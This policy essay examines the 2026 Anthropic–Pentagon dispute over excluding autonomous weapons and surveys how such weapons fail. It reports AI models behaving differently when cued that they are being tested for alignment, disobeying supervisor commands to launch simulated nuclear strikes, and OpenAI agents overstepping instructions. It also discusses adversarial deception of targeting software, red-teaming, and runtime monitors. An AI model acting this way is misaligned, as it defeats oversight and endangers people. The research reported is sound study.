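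Michael made the practical case in a four-page memorandum dated March 2. He wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Two episodes worried him. At a meeting on December 4, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports in the court record identifying the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3.

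The complaint about the contractor looks weak, because nothing in the record shows that Anthropic tried to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. The telephone call is a better argument, since no commander should have to call a company for permission during an attack. But agreeing on the exceptions in advance would solve that problem without giving up the limit.

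### Two designations and two courts

On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal letter Anthropic received on March 4 was much narrower. Amodei (2026) read it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, according to *Where things stand with the Department of War*. The same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a deal, writing "I think we are very close here".

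Hegseth relied on two laws with different definitions of a supply chain risk, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| The risk | An adversary may sabotage or maliciously subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so that it fails to do its job, on the court's reading |
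| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic on March 26 and called the government's theory "Orwellian" in her ruling, the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) reported. In her final ruling in August, she found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for public criticism, and had not given it a proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a model the Pentagon was already using. Once Claude is installed, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or read what the Pentagon types into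 it.

The Washington court was more sympathetic to Hegseth. In April it refused to suspend the designation, citing an "active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In its September opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), the court traced the Pentagon's decision to Anthropic's refusal to relax its contract terms. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

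Bot Mutiny reports that the majority answered the point that Anthropic has no off switch by saying that the company trains each new version of Claude and the military cannot keep using an old one for ever. This is technically fair, since a new version could refuse work that the old one did. But the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test every version before approving it for use. Those tests would probably catch an outright refusal, though they might miss a subtle change.

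The litigation raised doubts about how much the tests would catch. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers told Judge Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority in Washington, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This argument helped the Pentagon in court but creates a problem for it elsewhere, because if testers cannot establish whether Claude would refuse an order, they will also struggle to establish that a similar model from another company picks the right targets.

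Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the 2018 law at deception and subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. That warning applies to any developer considering an exclusion in a defence contract.

Anthropic's defeat in Washington left the Pentagon free to keep Claude out. MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon had already replaced about two-thirds of its Anthropic-based systems by June, and a government lawyer said it meant to finish by September 30, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors,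 according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The case was still open in November.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours after Trump's order. According to OpenAI's published account, the contract allows all lawful purposes but bars the military from using the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The clause sounds similar to Anthropic's exclusion but adds little to the Pentagon's existing rules, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a human to approve each strike. OpenAI says the contract refers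 to those rules as they stood at signing, so weakening the directive later should not loosen the contract.

OpenAI also kept some practical controls. It runs its models only in the cloud, maintains its own safety filters, and keeps some staff with security clearances involved. The cloud rule makes it hard to put the model inside a drone that may lose its radio link, but doesn't keep the model out of headquarters software that sends drones their targets. Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a leaked internal message, and later apologised for the message's tone.

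The Information reported in April that Google's contract for classified work allows any lawful government purpose. The contract states that the military should not use the system for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. Axios reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems in February. Axios did not report any exclusions set by xAI.

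| Developer | What the term forbids | Who enforces it | Does it treat research differently from use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lethal autonomous warfare | The Pentagon; Anthropic cannot see or stop a breach | No published distinction, but it offered joint research |
| OpenAI | Independently directing autonomous weapons where existing rules require human control | The Pentagon, with OpenAI's filters, staff and cloud-only rule | No separate research term published |
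| Google | Autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, as reported | The Pentagon | None reported |
| xAI | Nothing beyond the law, as reported | The Pentagon | None reported |

The terms differ less in practice than their wording suggests, because all of them rely mainly on the Pentagon to police itself. None of the known wording settles whether a developer and the military may test a model as the controller of an autonomous weapon while the ban on using it that way remains in force.

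### Could an exclusion help research?

An exclusion could arguably make room for safety research. While it is in force, the military cannot put an untested model in charge of a weapon. If the military wants the model badly enough, it has to offer the developer something in return, such as realistic trials and data on failures. Meanwhile, engineers have time to fix the problems the trials reveal.

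An AI company's exclusion keeps only its own model out of autonomous weapons, and only if the customer honours it. Hegseth told Amodei in February that the department had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns. If the military replaces a careful developer with a careless one, the weapons may be less reliable than they would have been without the exclusion.

The best reply is that exclusions could work if most leading developers adopted them, because the Pentagon would then have no equally good model to switch to. This idea has some support inside the other companies, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief for Anthropic in the Washington case, but their employers signed with the Pentagon anyway. After the September ruling, any company that joined such an effort would also risk a designation that Anthropic says has cost it billions of dollars in business.

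The evidence on developers' bargaining power is mixed. Michael was still exchanging drafts with Amodei after Hegseth had announced the ban. In the spring the government worked with Anthropic on Mythos, and the National Security Agency began to deploy it. Officials plainly wanted the company's best models, but the Pentagon still did not accept joint research. A developer would probably do better to ask for a specific trial, with a budget and a date, than to make a general offer alongside a refusal.

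Critics of exclusions can also argue that a developer outside defence work loses access to the data it needs. Reliability research for weapons requires recordings from military sensors, examples of enemy decoys and logs of failures, and the armed forces hold most of these. The court record weakens this objection. Even when the two were on good terms, Anthropic neither ran nor supervised the Pentagon's evaluations of Claude, and it could not see how staff used the model. It received only feedback and requests. Dropping the exclusion would not have given it the data either, so a developer that wants data has to negotiate for it separately.

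Delaying fully autonomous weapons helps only if someone uses the time for safety research. The White House's June order to prioritise reliability research included no funding, and most of the time since February has been spent on litigation and on moving the Pentagon to other suppliers.

An exclusion can also hinder research. A clause that forbids any use of a model "for autonomous weapons" might cover a simulation in which the model picks targets. A cautious company lawyer would tell the engineers to stop, and they would never learn how often the model picks the wrong target. Anyone deciding whether the exclusion should end needs to know that error rate.

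People who oppose these weapons on principle have reason to object to safety research, because a developer that fixes a model's targeting errors helps the military use the model without human approval sooner. Anthropic's position, at least as written, accepts that outcome. Someone who wants a permanent ban would see the offer of joint research as helping to build the weapon.

Another objection is that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, made this argument in the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington, as summarised in its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. The institute also argues that a supplier that can withhold vital technology or put conditions on it creates a risk even if it means no harm.

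Anthropic agrees with much of this. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he offered to help it move to another supplier. Judge Lin held that the Pentagon was free to choose any vendor. A company does not command troops by declining to sell a product for one purpose. The objection is stronger when the military has come to depend on the product, because a restriction can disrupt planned operations, and when the company wants to approve exceptions during a battle. It is much weaker against a limit that the company states before anyone signs a contract. "Any lawful use" is a department policy that Hegseth set by memorandum, and Congress has never voted to let general-purpose models choose whom to kill.

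### A term that forbids use but permits testing

Most of these problems come from treating testing as a kind of use. The two are easy enough to separate in a contract. A Senate bill from June 2026, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 4656, already has suitable wording. It defines "operational deployment" as use in a real military activity "other than testing, training, evaluation, or experimentation conducted in a controlled environment". A contract could build on that definition roughly as follows:

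- **Use.** The military will not use the model in any operation to select and attack targets unless a human has approved each target.
- **Testing.** The military and the developer may test the model on those same tasks in simulation, on recorded data and on closed ranges, with nobody in danger from its choices.
- **Data.** The military will give the developer's cleared staff the test results, including every wrongful engagement and the sensor data behind it.
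- **Lifting the ban.** Before the tests begin, both sides will agree which results would allow use in a particular weapon within stated operating limits. An independent tester will judge whether the model has met them.
- **Control.** The developer will have no means of disabling an installed model and no say in individual operations.
- **New versions.** A new version of the model starts under the ban, whatever the old one achieved.

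Without the requirement for a closed range, a military service might call a combat mission an experiment. The rule on new versions would be unpopular because developers replace models every few months and trials are slow. Testers could shorten the process by repeating only the trials most likely to expose a change, but they would have to show that those trials were enough.

An independent tester is important because the developer and the military both have reasons to want the weapon to pass. The developer could sell more, and the military would get its weapon. The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would be the natural choice if it had not lost so many staff.

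This term would not have satisfied Hegseth, who wanted no restrictions. It would address the Pentagon's more practical complaints, because commanders would not need to call anyone and the company could not make the model stop working. Enforcement would still be weak, because a developer that cannot see how the military uses its model has to rely on someone else to check. The contract should therefore also let the independent tester inspect usage logs.

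### How the White House memorandum treats suppliers

The White House memorandum of June 5, NSPM-11, turns the Pentagon's fear about Claude into a rule for all suppliers. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American personnel depend on for their missions. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

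It is unclear whether this rule forbids exclusions. A remote off switch clearly breaks it. A customer's promise not to use a model in certain weapons arguably complies, because it gives the developer no technical means to stop that use. But an official who disliked exclusions could argue that the right to sue over a breach is a way of preventing use. A developer that trained its model to refuse targeting work would be more likely to break the rule, because the refusal would prevent the use directly. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a note to clients, the law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the memorandum's policies into contract requirements, which may settle the question.

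As far as the law permits, agency heads must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This includes contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor. A single refusal would not obviously amount to a repeated pattern, but the memorandum does not specify how many refusals would.

The memorandum does leave room for research. Agency heads may set up a process for waivers of up to a year, and "test and evaluation arrangements" are among the possible reasons listed. The agency head must personally report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. An agency could therefore keep testing a model from a company it had otherwise dropped. It doesn't have to, however, and a year is short for a programme that must build test ranges, collect failures, fix the model and test it again. The memorandum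 also directs the Pentagon and other agencies to form partnerships with willing companies, including joint exercises in which experts try to break AI systems. The stated purpose is to protect American AI from theft and attack, but similar exercises could show how an enemy might deceive a targeting model.

### What S. 4656 would do

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced S. 4656 on June 2, three days before Trump signed the memorandum. The bill would have the Pentagon's contracts require developers of advanced models to report the theft of a model or tampering with its training data within 72 hours. They would have seven days to report a serious weakness or worrying behaviour that they had not already disclosed, including deceptive behaviour and "unauthorized autonomous action". The Pentagon would add the clause to existing contracts as well as new ones, and would have to tell the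 armed services committees of Congress within a week of receiving a report. The bill neither protects nor forbids a developer's exclusions.

These reports could help reliability research more than an exclusion would. A developer usually sees its model's odd behaviour first, often in civilian use, and the military needs to know about it before trusting the same model with a weapon. But the bill does not require the Pentagon to tell developers how their models failed in military use.

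The bill's limits on weapons are much broader than Anthropic's. It would forbid the Pentagon to "develop, procure, field, or employ" autonomous weapons, including those with a human on the loop. It makes exceptions for weapons such as supervised guns that defend bases and ships against incoming fire, but each would still need testing and legal review.

The word "develop" could prevent engineers from building the prototype they need to measure its errors, a problem that a careful contract would avoid. The Secretary could ask Congress to authorise a particular weapon, but the bill requires only that Congress pass a resolution before the weapon is fielded, and the resolution's set wording approves "operational deployment". The bill offers no clear way to get permission for a prototype alone.

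A request would have to explain why weapons with a human in the loop could not do the job and how the proposed weapon would comply with the law of war, but it would not have to include test results. Another part of the bill requires realistic testing before deployment and a summary for Congress, but the summary could arrive after the vote. Permission would last three years, and to renew it, the Secretary would have to certify that the weapon had stayed within its approved limits.

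## How do autonomous weapons go wrong, and what research could prevent it?

An autonomous weapon can attack the wrong thing because its recognition software encounters conditions that its training images did not cover, the enemy deceives it, or a radio link or piece of code fails. If a general model such as Claude or GPT picks the targets, it may also give different answers to the same question or misinterpret its orders. Any of these failures becomes much worse when a whole fleet shares it, or when an opposing system reacts to the mistake. Engineers have partial remedies for most of these problems. They know least about enemy deception, because almost nobody has measured it under realistic conditions.

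Studies of radar and camera images mostly test narrow recognition software, while studies of war games and legal judgement test general-purpose models. Results for one kind of software are a poor guide to how the other will perform.

### Conditions unlike the training data

Training adjusts recognition software until its labels for a set of images match the correct ones. The software may learn to rely on anything that happens to separate a tank from a lorry in those images, including the background, the season or the camera angle. Those cues can disappear over different ground, but the software still produces a label and a confidence score, and the score may be high.

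Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), mostly from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, measured this for narrow recognition software in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*. They trained classifiers to sort radar images into ten types of target, using simulated images that closely matched a set of real ones. On the real images, the classifiers got between 11% and 26% right, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing.

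The team then added heavy random noise to the training images, which presumably made the classifiers less sensitive to backgrounds and single pixels. Accuracy on the real images rose to between 73% and 92%. This is a large gain from a simple change, but the researchers chose the noise level that worked best on the real images, and a developer with no real images of a new enemy vehicle could not do that. The classifiers differed only in the random numbers that training started from, yet the worst made more than three times as many errors as the best. A test of one version is therefore weak evidence about the next, even when the data and design stay the same.

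Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested whether public software could detect targets without training on military images. They ran eight families of popular object detectors on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway, with snow, rain and trees in the way. The best detector approached 30% average precision. This score combines how many objects the software finds, how many of its detections are right and how closely it outlines them, so 30% does not mean it missed 70% of the vehicles. The task was easy in one respect, because the software only had to tell people from vehicles, and a civilian van counted as the same class as a battle tank. Extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities improved results on images taken from the air but worsened them on images taken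 from the ground. The researchers concluded that training on military images is still crucial.

A weapon that cannot recognise everything would be safer if it could detect when it was likely to be wrong. Researchers try to calibrate the confidence scores that a system gives its labels, so that, for example, about 90% of the labels scored at 90% are correct. Designers can then set a threshold below which the weapon holds its fire or refers the case to a human. Computer scientists call this abstention, or selective prediction.

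Suppose the software labels 1,000 vehicles as missile launchers and 50 of the labels are wrong. It abstains on the 200 labels with the lowest scores, which include 40 of the errors. The other 800 labels contain 10 errors, so the error rate on the cases it acts on falls from 5% to 1.25%, and humans have 200 cases to examine.

Standard methods can keep this remaining error rate below a chosen level, but the guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the ones used to set the threshold, as *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) explains. That assumption fails in war whenever the weather, the front line or the enemy's equipment changes. The paper studies methods that instead keep learning from partial feedback. A weapon would often get such feedback late or never, because someone has to find out what it hit.

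When to refer a case also depends on the human who receives it. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) adds the cost of a review and the reviewer's own error rate to the calculation. In a simplified version, let *p* be the chance that the machine is wrong, *h* the chance that the human reviewer is wrong, *L* the harm of a wrongful attack and *c* the cost of a review, including the delay. Acting without a review has an expected cost of *pL*, and referring the case costs *c* + *hL*. Referral is better when

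*p* > *h* + *c*/*L*

If the harm of a wrongful attack is 1,000 times the burden of a review, and the reviewer errs 2% of the time, the weapon should refer any case with more than a 2.1% chance of error. When civilians could die, *L* is so large that *c*/*L* is close to zero, and the weapon should refer every case in which the human is less likely than the weapon to be wrong. The benefit of abstention therefore depends heavily on how many errors human reviewers catch. If jamming has cut the link, the weapon cannot refer the case and can only hold its fire.

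Engineers can also try to detect unfamiliar conditions directly. Any safety claim for an autonomous system applies only within its operating limits, so the system must detect when it has left them, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025). Rainey and colleagues tested a leading method on their radar classifiers. The method measures how far each new image lies from the training images in the classifier's internal representation.

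The detector caught gross mismatches, flagging every photograph of small objects and every image of pure noise. It was misleading on vehicles. In the four classifiers the team examined closely, it flagged between 48% and 92% of the clean simulated images as unfamiliar, although the classifiers labelled them accurately. It flagged only 16% to 32% of the real images, on which the classifiers were less accurate. A weapon that relied on this detector would probably detect a broken sensor but might well miss a new type of lorry. It would hold its fire on many targets it had recognised correctly and attack some it had misidentified.

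### Deliberate deception

An enemy can deceive an autonomous weapon by putting out inflatable tanks with heaters inside, covering real vehicles so that the software overlooks them, or transmitting false radar and navigation signals. It can also make civilians look like targets. For example, someone who wanted to provoke an atrocity might disguise a bus as a missile launcher. Deception is harder to deal with than unfamiliar weather because the enemy looks for tricks that fool the software and then repeats them. An error rate from tests on ordinary vehicles gives little idea of how often such tricks will work.

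In the best-known measurement, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign in 2018 and filmed it from a moving car. A narrow image classifier classified it as a speed limit sign in about 85% of the video frames, though a human driver would still have recognised it as a stop sign. The researchers knew exactly how the classifier worked, but an enemy might not.

Nobody knows how well such tricks would work in combat. Researchers have manipulated AI by controlling its input since at least 2014, but they usually test their attacks in much tidier settings than a battlefield, according to *SABER*, a programme description from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. It concludes that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

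SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is meant to fill this gap. It will build a red team, a group that plays the enemy and tries to break the system. The programme lasts about two years, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. The team plans for four months, attacks uncrewed ground vehicles for nine months, then moves on to drones and finally writes up its methods. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media that earlier work had focused too much on the model. An enemy can also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the process that produces the model.

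DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the red team must consider several sensors at once. The ground vehicle carries cameras and lidar, which measures distance with a laser, and the drone carries ordinary and thermal cameras. This should make the tests more realistic, since a painted sheet that fools a camera may look cold to a thermal sensor. DARPA reports that Bastian is particularly concerned about enemies who combine several kinds of attack. These documents describe plans and give no success rate for the attacks.

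Engineers can defend against such attacks by inventing their own and adding them to the training data, which helps against similar attacks but perhaps not against a new one. They can also require two kinds of sensor to agree before the weapon fires, so that a decoy has to fool both. The weapon would then attack fewer decoys but also miss more real targets, because hiding a launcher from one sensor would be enough to protect it.

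Private companies may not do much of this work unprompted. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry red teams were concentrating on generative AI and large language models and neglecting the older kind of machine learning used in battlefield systems. If that is still true, the software that picks out targets gets less outside scrutiny than chatbots do.

### Lost links and software faults

A human supervising an autonomous weapon can stop an attack only while the radio link works. The weapon's designers have to decide in advance whether it will fly home, circle or continue the attack if the enemy jams the link. Flying home is safest for civilians, but an enemy could then defeat the whole fleet with a jammer, so armed forces have a strong reason to let the weapon continue.

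Software can also fail without enemy interference. In February 1991, an American Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for about 100 hours. Its clock counted in tenths of a second, which a computer cannot store exactly in binary, and the rounding error had grown to a third of a second. An incoming Scud missile travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the system searched the wrong part of the sky. The battery never fired, and the Scud killed 28 American soldiers. The fault did not involve AI. The Army had not expected crews to run a battery for so long without a restart, so the crew had in effect exceeded its operating limits without knowing it.

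One defence against such faults is an independent monitor, a small separate program that checks each action before the weapon carries it out.

1. The main software, which may contain a neural network that nobody fully understands, proposes an action such as a turn or a shot.
2. The monitor predicts the result and compares it with fixed limits, such as a minimum height, a boundary on the map or a time after which the weapon may not fire.
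3. If the action would break a limit, the monitor blocks it and hands control to a simple backup program, which climbs, turns away or locks the weapon.

Engineers can keep a monitor that overrides unsafe actions short enough to check line by line, which is impossible with a large neural network. The X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for tests, has such monitors. In 2023, AI software flew it in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, and pilots aboard the X-62A could also switch the software off.

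Monitors are better at limiting where and when a drone flies than at checking what it attacks. A simple program can check height, position and time, but it cannot tell a missile launcher from a civilian lorry. That takes recognition software, and a monitor that used it could make the same mistakes as the system it was checking. So a monitor can keep a drone inside a ten-kilometre square and stop it after an hour, but it cannot prevent an attack on the wrong lorry inside the square. Even the position check depends on accurate inputs. If the enemy fakes the satellite navigation signal, the monitor checks a false position and may let the drone leave the square.

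Developers also have to test these safeguards on real equipment. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a paper on testing autonomous systems in simulation, lists the reliability of a hardware kill switch among the things a simulation cannot measure.

### General models that err inconsistently or misread instructions

Anthropic refused to let Claude run fully autonomous weapons, saying that general models are unreliable. Missy Cummings, a former US Navy combat pilot, welcomed the refusal and wants human oversight of every military use of AI, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic challenges Pentagon fines after refusal to let its technology be used* (2026). That was in March, and models have improved a great deal since then, but their unreliability is still a problem.

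*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 general models on tasks that most people find simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The researchers wrote four versions of each of 136 tasks and ran every version six times. From the results, they calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of a task's four versions four times. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on this stricter measure.

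| Model | A single answer is right | All 16 answers are right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (ninth) | 93.4% | 73.7% |

The right-hand column is more relevant to a weapon, because a weapon may have to assess thousands of vehicles and a single error can kill someone.

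Visual perception errors caused 73% of the wrong answers. Models often misjudged positions or directions, or miscounted, and they repeatedly struggled with partly hidden objects, which can include vehicles under trees. Longer reasoning helped little with pictures. On the stricter measure, raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high added 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but only 3 on vision tasks.

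The exam was not military. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so models probably do better on everyday pictures. People made mistakes too, and one person working alone got 91% of the basic versions right. But in the wider set of questions the researchers started from, people were most accurate on pictures, the hardest category for the models.

A developer could ask the model several times, act only if the answers agree, and pass disagreements to a human. This would catch random slips, but across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try. The share seems to be much higher for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 97.9% when one correct answer in four tries was enough and 97.5% when all four had to be correct. Asking it again would hardly have helped. However, testers have a better chance of finding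 repeated errors than random ones before the model is used in a war.

Models also misread requests. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model either solved the familiar version of an altered puzzle or accepted a false premise. Such mistakes would be dangerous with military orders, because this week's rules of engagement may differ from last week's by a single clause. OpenAI has also reported cases in which its agents overstepped their instructions.

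### How general models handle war games and the law of war

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) also found inconsistency in military judgement. Researchers from CSIS and Scale AI gave eight models expert-written scenarios about nuclear policy and asked every question five times. On questions about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. The researchers shuffled the options each time and used a setting that allows some randomness, so a developer could make the answers more consistent. More consistent answers would not necessarily be better, and these questions had no official right answer.

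The law of armed conflict gives testers a firmer standard for judging models' recommendations. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios built from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. The scenarios included legal problems such as human shields and protected sites beside military targets. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, making lawful recommendations in 92% of cases. Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, did so in 31%. Compressing that model from 16 bits per number to 4, to save memory, lowered its score to 7.5%.

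A large model needs more computing power than a drone can carry, so it has to run elsewhere and depends on a link that the enemy can jam. A small model can run on the drone but is much worse at following the law. The small models were also slow, answering within five seconds in fewer than 15% of the scenarios even after the heaviest compression.

Most of the breaches happened because a model failed to identify a legal rule that applied. Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of the breaches and attacks on protected sites for 27%. How often a model refused military questions was a poor predictor of whether its recommendations were lawful. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused slightly more often than Claude but gave more unlawful recommendations.

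The 92% figure should be treated with some caution because the three AI models that marked the answers, including Claude Opus 4.6, were also among the models under test. They marked by majority vote, using checklists written by three military lawyers. Even if the figure is accurate, the best model gave an unlawful recommendation in about one of every twelve cases, though the researchers had chosen cases with legal difficulties.

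Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts in which three models chose targets over many turns. All three chose some civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA-3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. The models also accepted more civilian harm as the conflict went on, which single-question tests would miss. All three have since had several successors, so the rates themselves are out of date.

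Models also differ in legal knowledge. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 language models on 519 questions from American military law, rules of engagement and ethics regulations, and found substantial variation. An armed service that switches to another supplier's model may therefore change how many unlawful targets its staff see.

The evidence on whether more reasoning makes models safer is mixed. Li and colleagues found that models were less likely to break the law by accident when they reasoned step by step. But Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a 2025 experiment on 12 models in which stronger reasoning did not reduce the danger. Some models in that simulation disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. Both results could hold if reasoning helps a model identify rules it would otherwise overlook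 but doesn't make it more likely to obey rules that conflict with its goal.

A model may also behave differently in any of these tests if it has signs that it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be, on a scale from 0 to 100, to start a war. Half of the questions began with an extra sentence telling the model that it was "tested for alignment with human values". That sentence lowered every model's average score, and the overall average fell from 21 to 7. Without the sentence, 17 of the 20 models gave the most weight to the chance of success, while with it, 12 gave the most weight to civilian victims. The cue was unusually blunt, and the experiment doesn't show that any model set out to deceive. Still, testers should make their trials look like ordinary use, and check whether the answers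 change when a trial looks like a test.

Another DARPA programme, ASIMOV, tries to measure how well autonomous weapons follow ethical norms. DARPA (2024) awarded seven contracts to develop ways to score the ethical difficulty of a situation and a system's readiness to handle it. The programme does not build weapons or write control software. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

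REBAR, a simulation study by Diller and colleagues, shows what such a score might look like. DARPA funded it, and several of the researchers work at Kitware, one of the seven ASIMOV contractors, though the paper does not mention the programme. The team sent a simulated drone to find and mark targets such as a mobile radar in 215 different set-ups. The drone classified military and civilian objects well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets close to civilian bystanders, even in the easier set-ups, and the team concluded that nobody should use it where bystanders are likely. The drone would have passed a test of recognition alone, because its weakness was in deciding what to do about the people it had recognised.

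The scoring cautiously rates a trial's difficulty by its easiest condition, so a drone that succeeds in thick fog at a very low altitude gets credit only for the altitude. But the main score leaves out failed checks, which lower a separate confidence figure instead, so a buyer who looks only at the score could prefer the worse of two runs. In one of the paper's examples, a drone fails an easier check and its score on that behaviour rises from 30 to 80, while its confidence drops from 100% to 50%.

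### Many copies failing alike

A thousand drones running the same software can all make the same mistake at once, whereas human soldiers make different mistakes at different times. Suppose the software confuses one type of harvester with a missile launcher. The fleet's record looks excellent for most of the year, until the harvest begins and every drone in the region starts mistaking harvesters for launchers. The fleet's average error rate over the year might match that of a human force, but its errors would come together, before anyone had time to notice a pattern.

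A second model from another company is less of a safeguard than it appears. Kelly and colleagues found that different general models often failed on the same question. In one spatial task with four versions, 15 of the 18 models got the same version wrong, but the models made very few errors in total on the other three. Narrow recognition software may have a similar problem. Nearly all the detectors that Liezenga and colleagues compared were trained on the same public image collection, and all struggled with small objects seen from the air.

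Buyers can reduce this risk by combining systems from different makers that also use different sensors and training data. They can also release a new version to a few weapons first and keep a way to halt the whole fleet. Shared software is easier to repair, though, because one correction fixes every copy that can receive it.

### Opposing systems that escalate

When both sides use autonomous weapons, a single error can also escalate into a wider exchange of fire. For example, a patrol drone might mistake a fishing boat for an attacker and fire, a drone on the other side might return fire at the patrol drone's ship, and the ship's defences might respond. After the first mistake, each machine may be following its rules correctly. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) warns of this in proxy wars, where an autonomous weapon could misidentify a target or hit the forces of a great power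 that backs the other side. This warning is a forecast and is not based on a measured rate of such incidents.

The measurements come from general models in war games. In a 2024 study that Fujimoto and Benz summarise, all five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and with little warning. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three newer models led rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. In 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal gesture to surrender. Threats provoked a stronger response more often than they made the other side back down. Deadlines made one model, GPT-5.2, far more aggressive. On a scale where 1,000 means all-out nuclear war, its typical peak was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a time limit.

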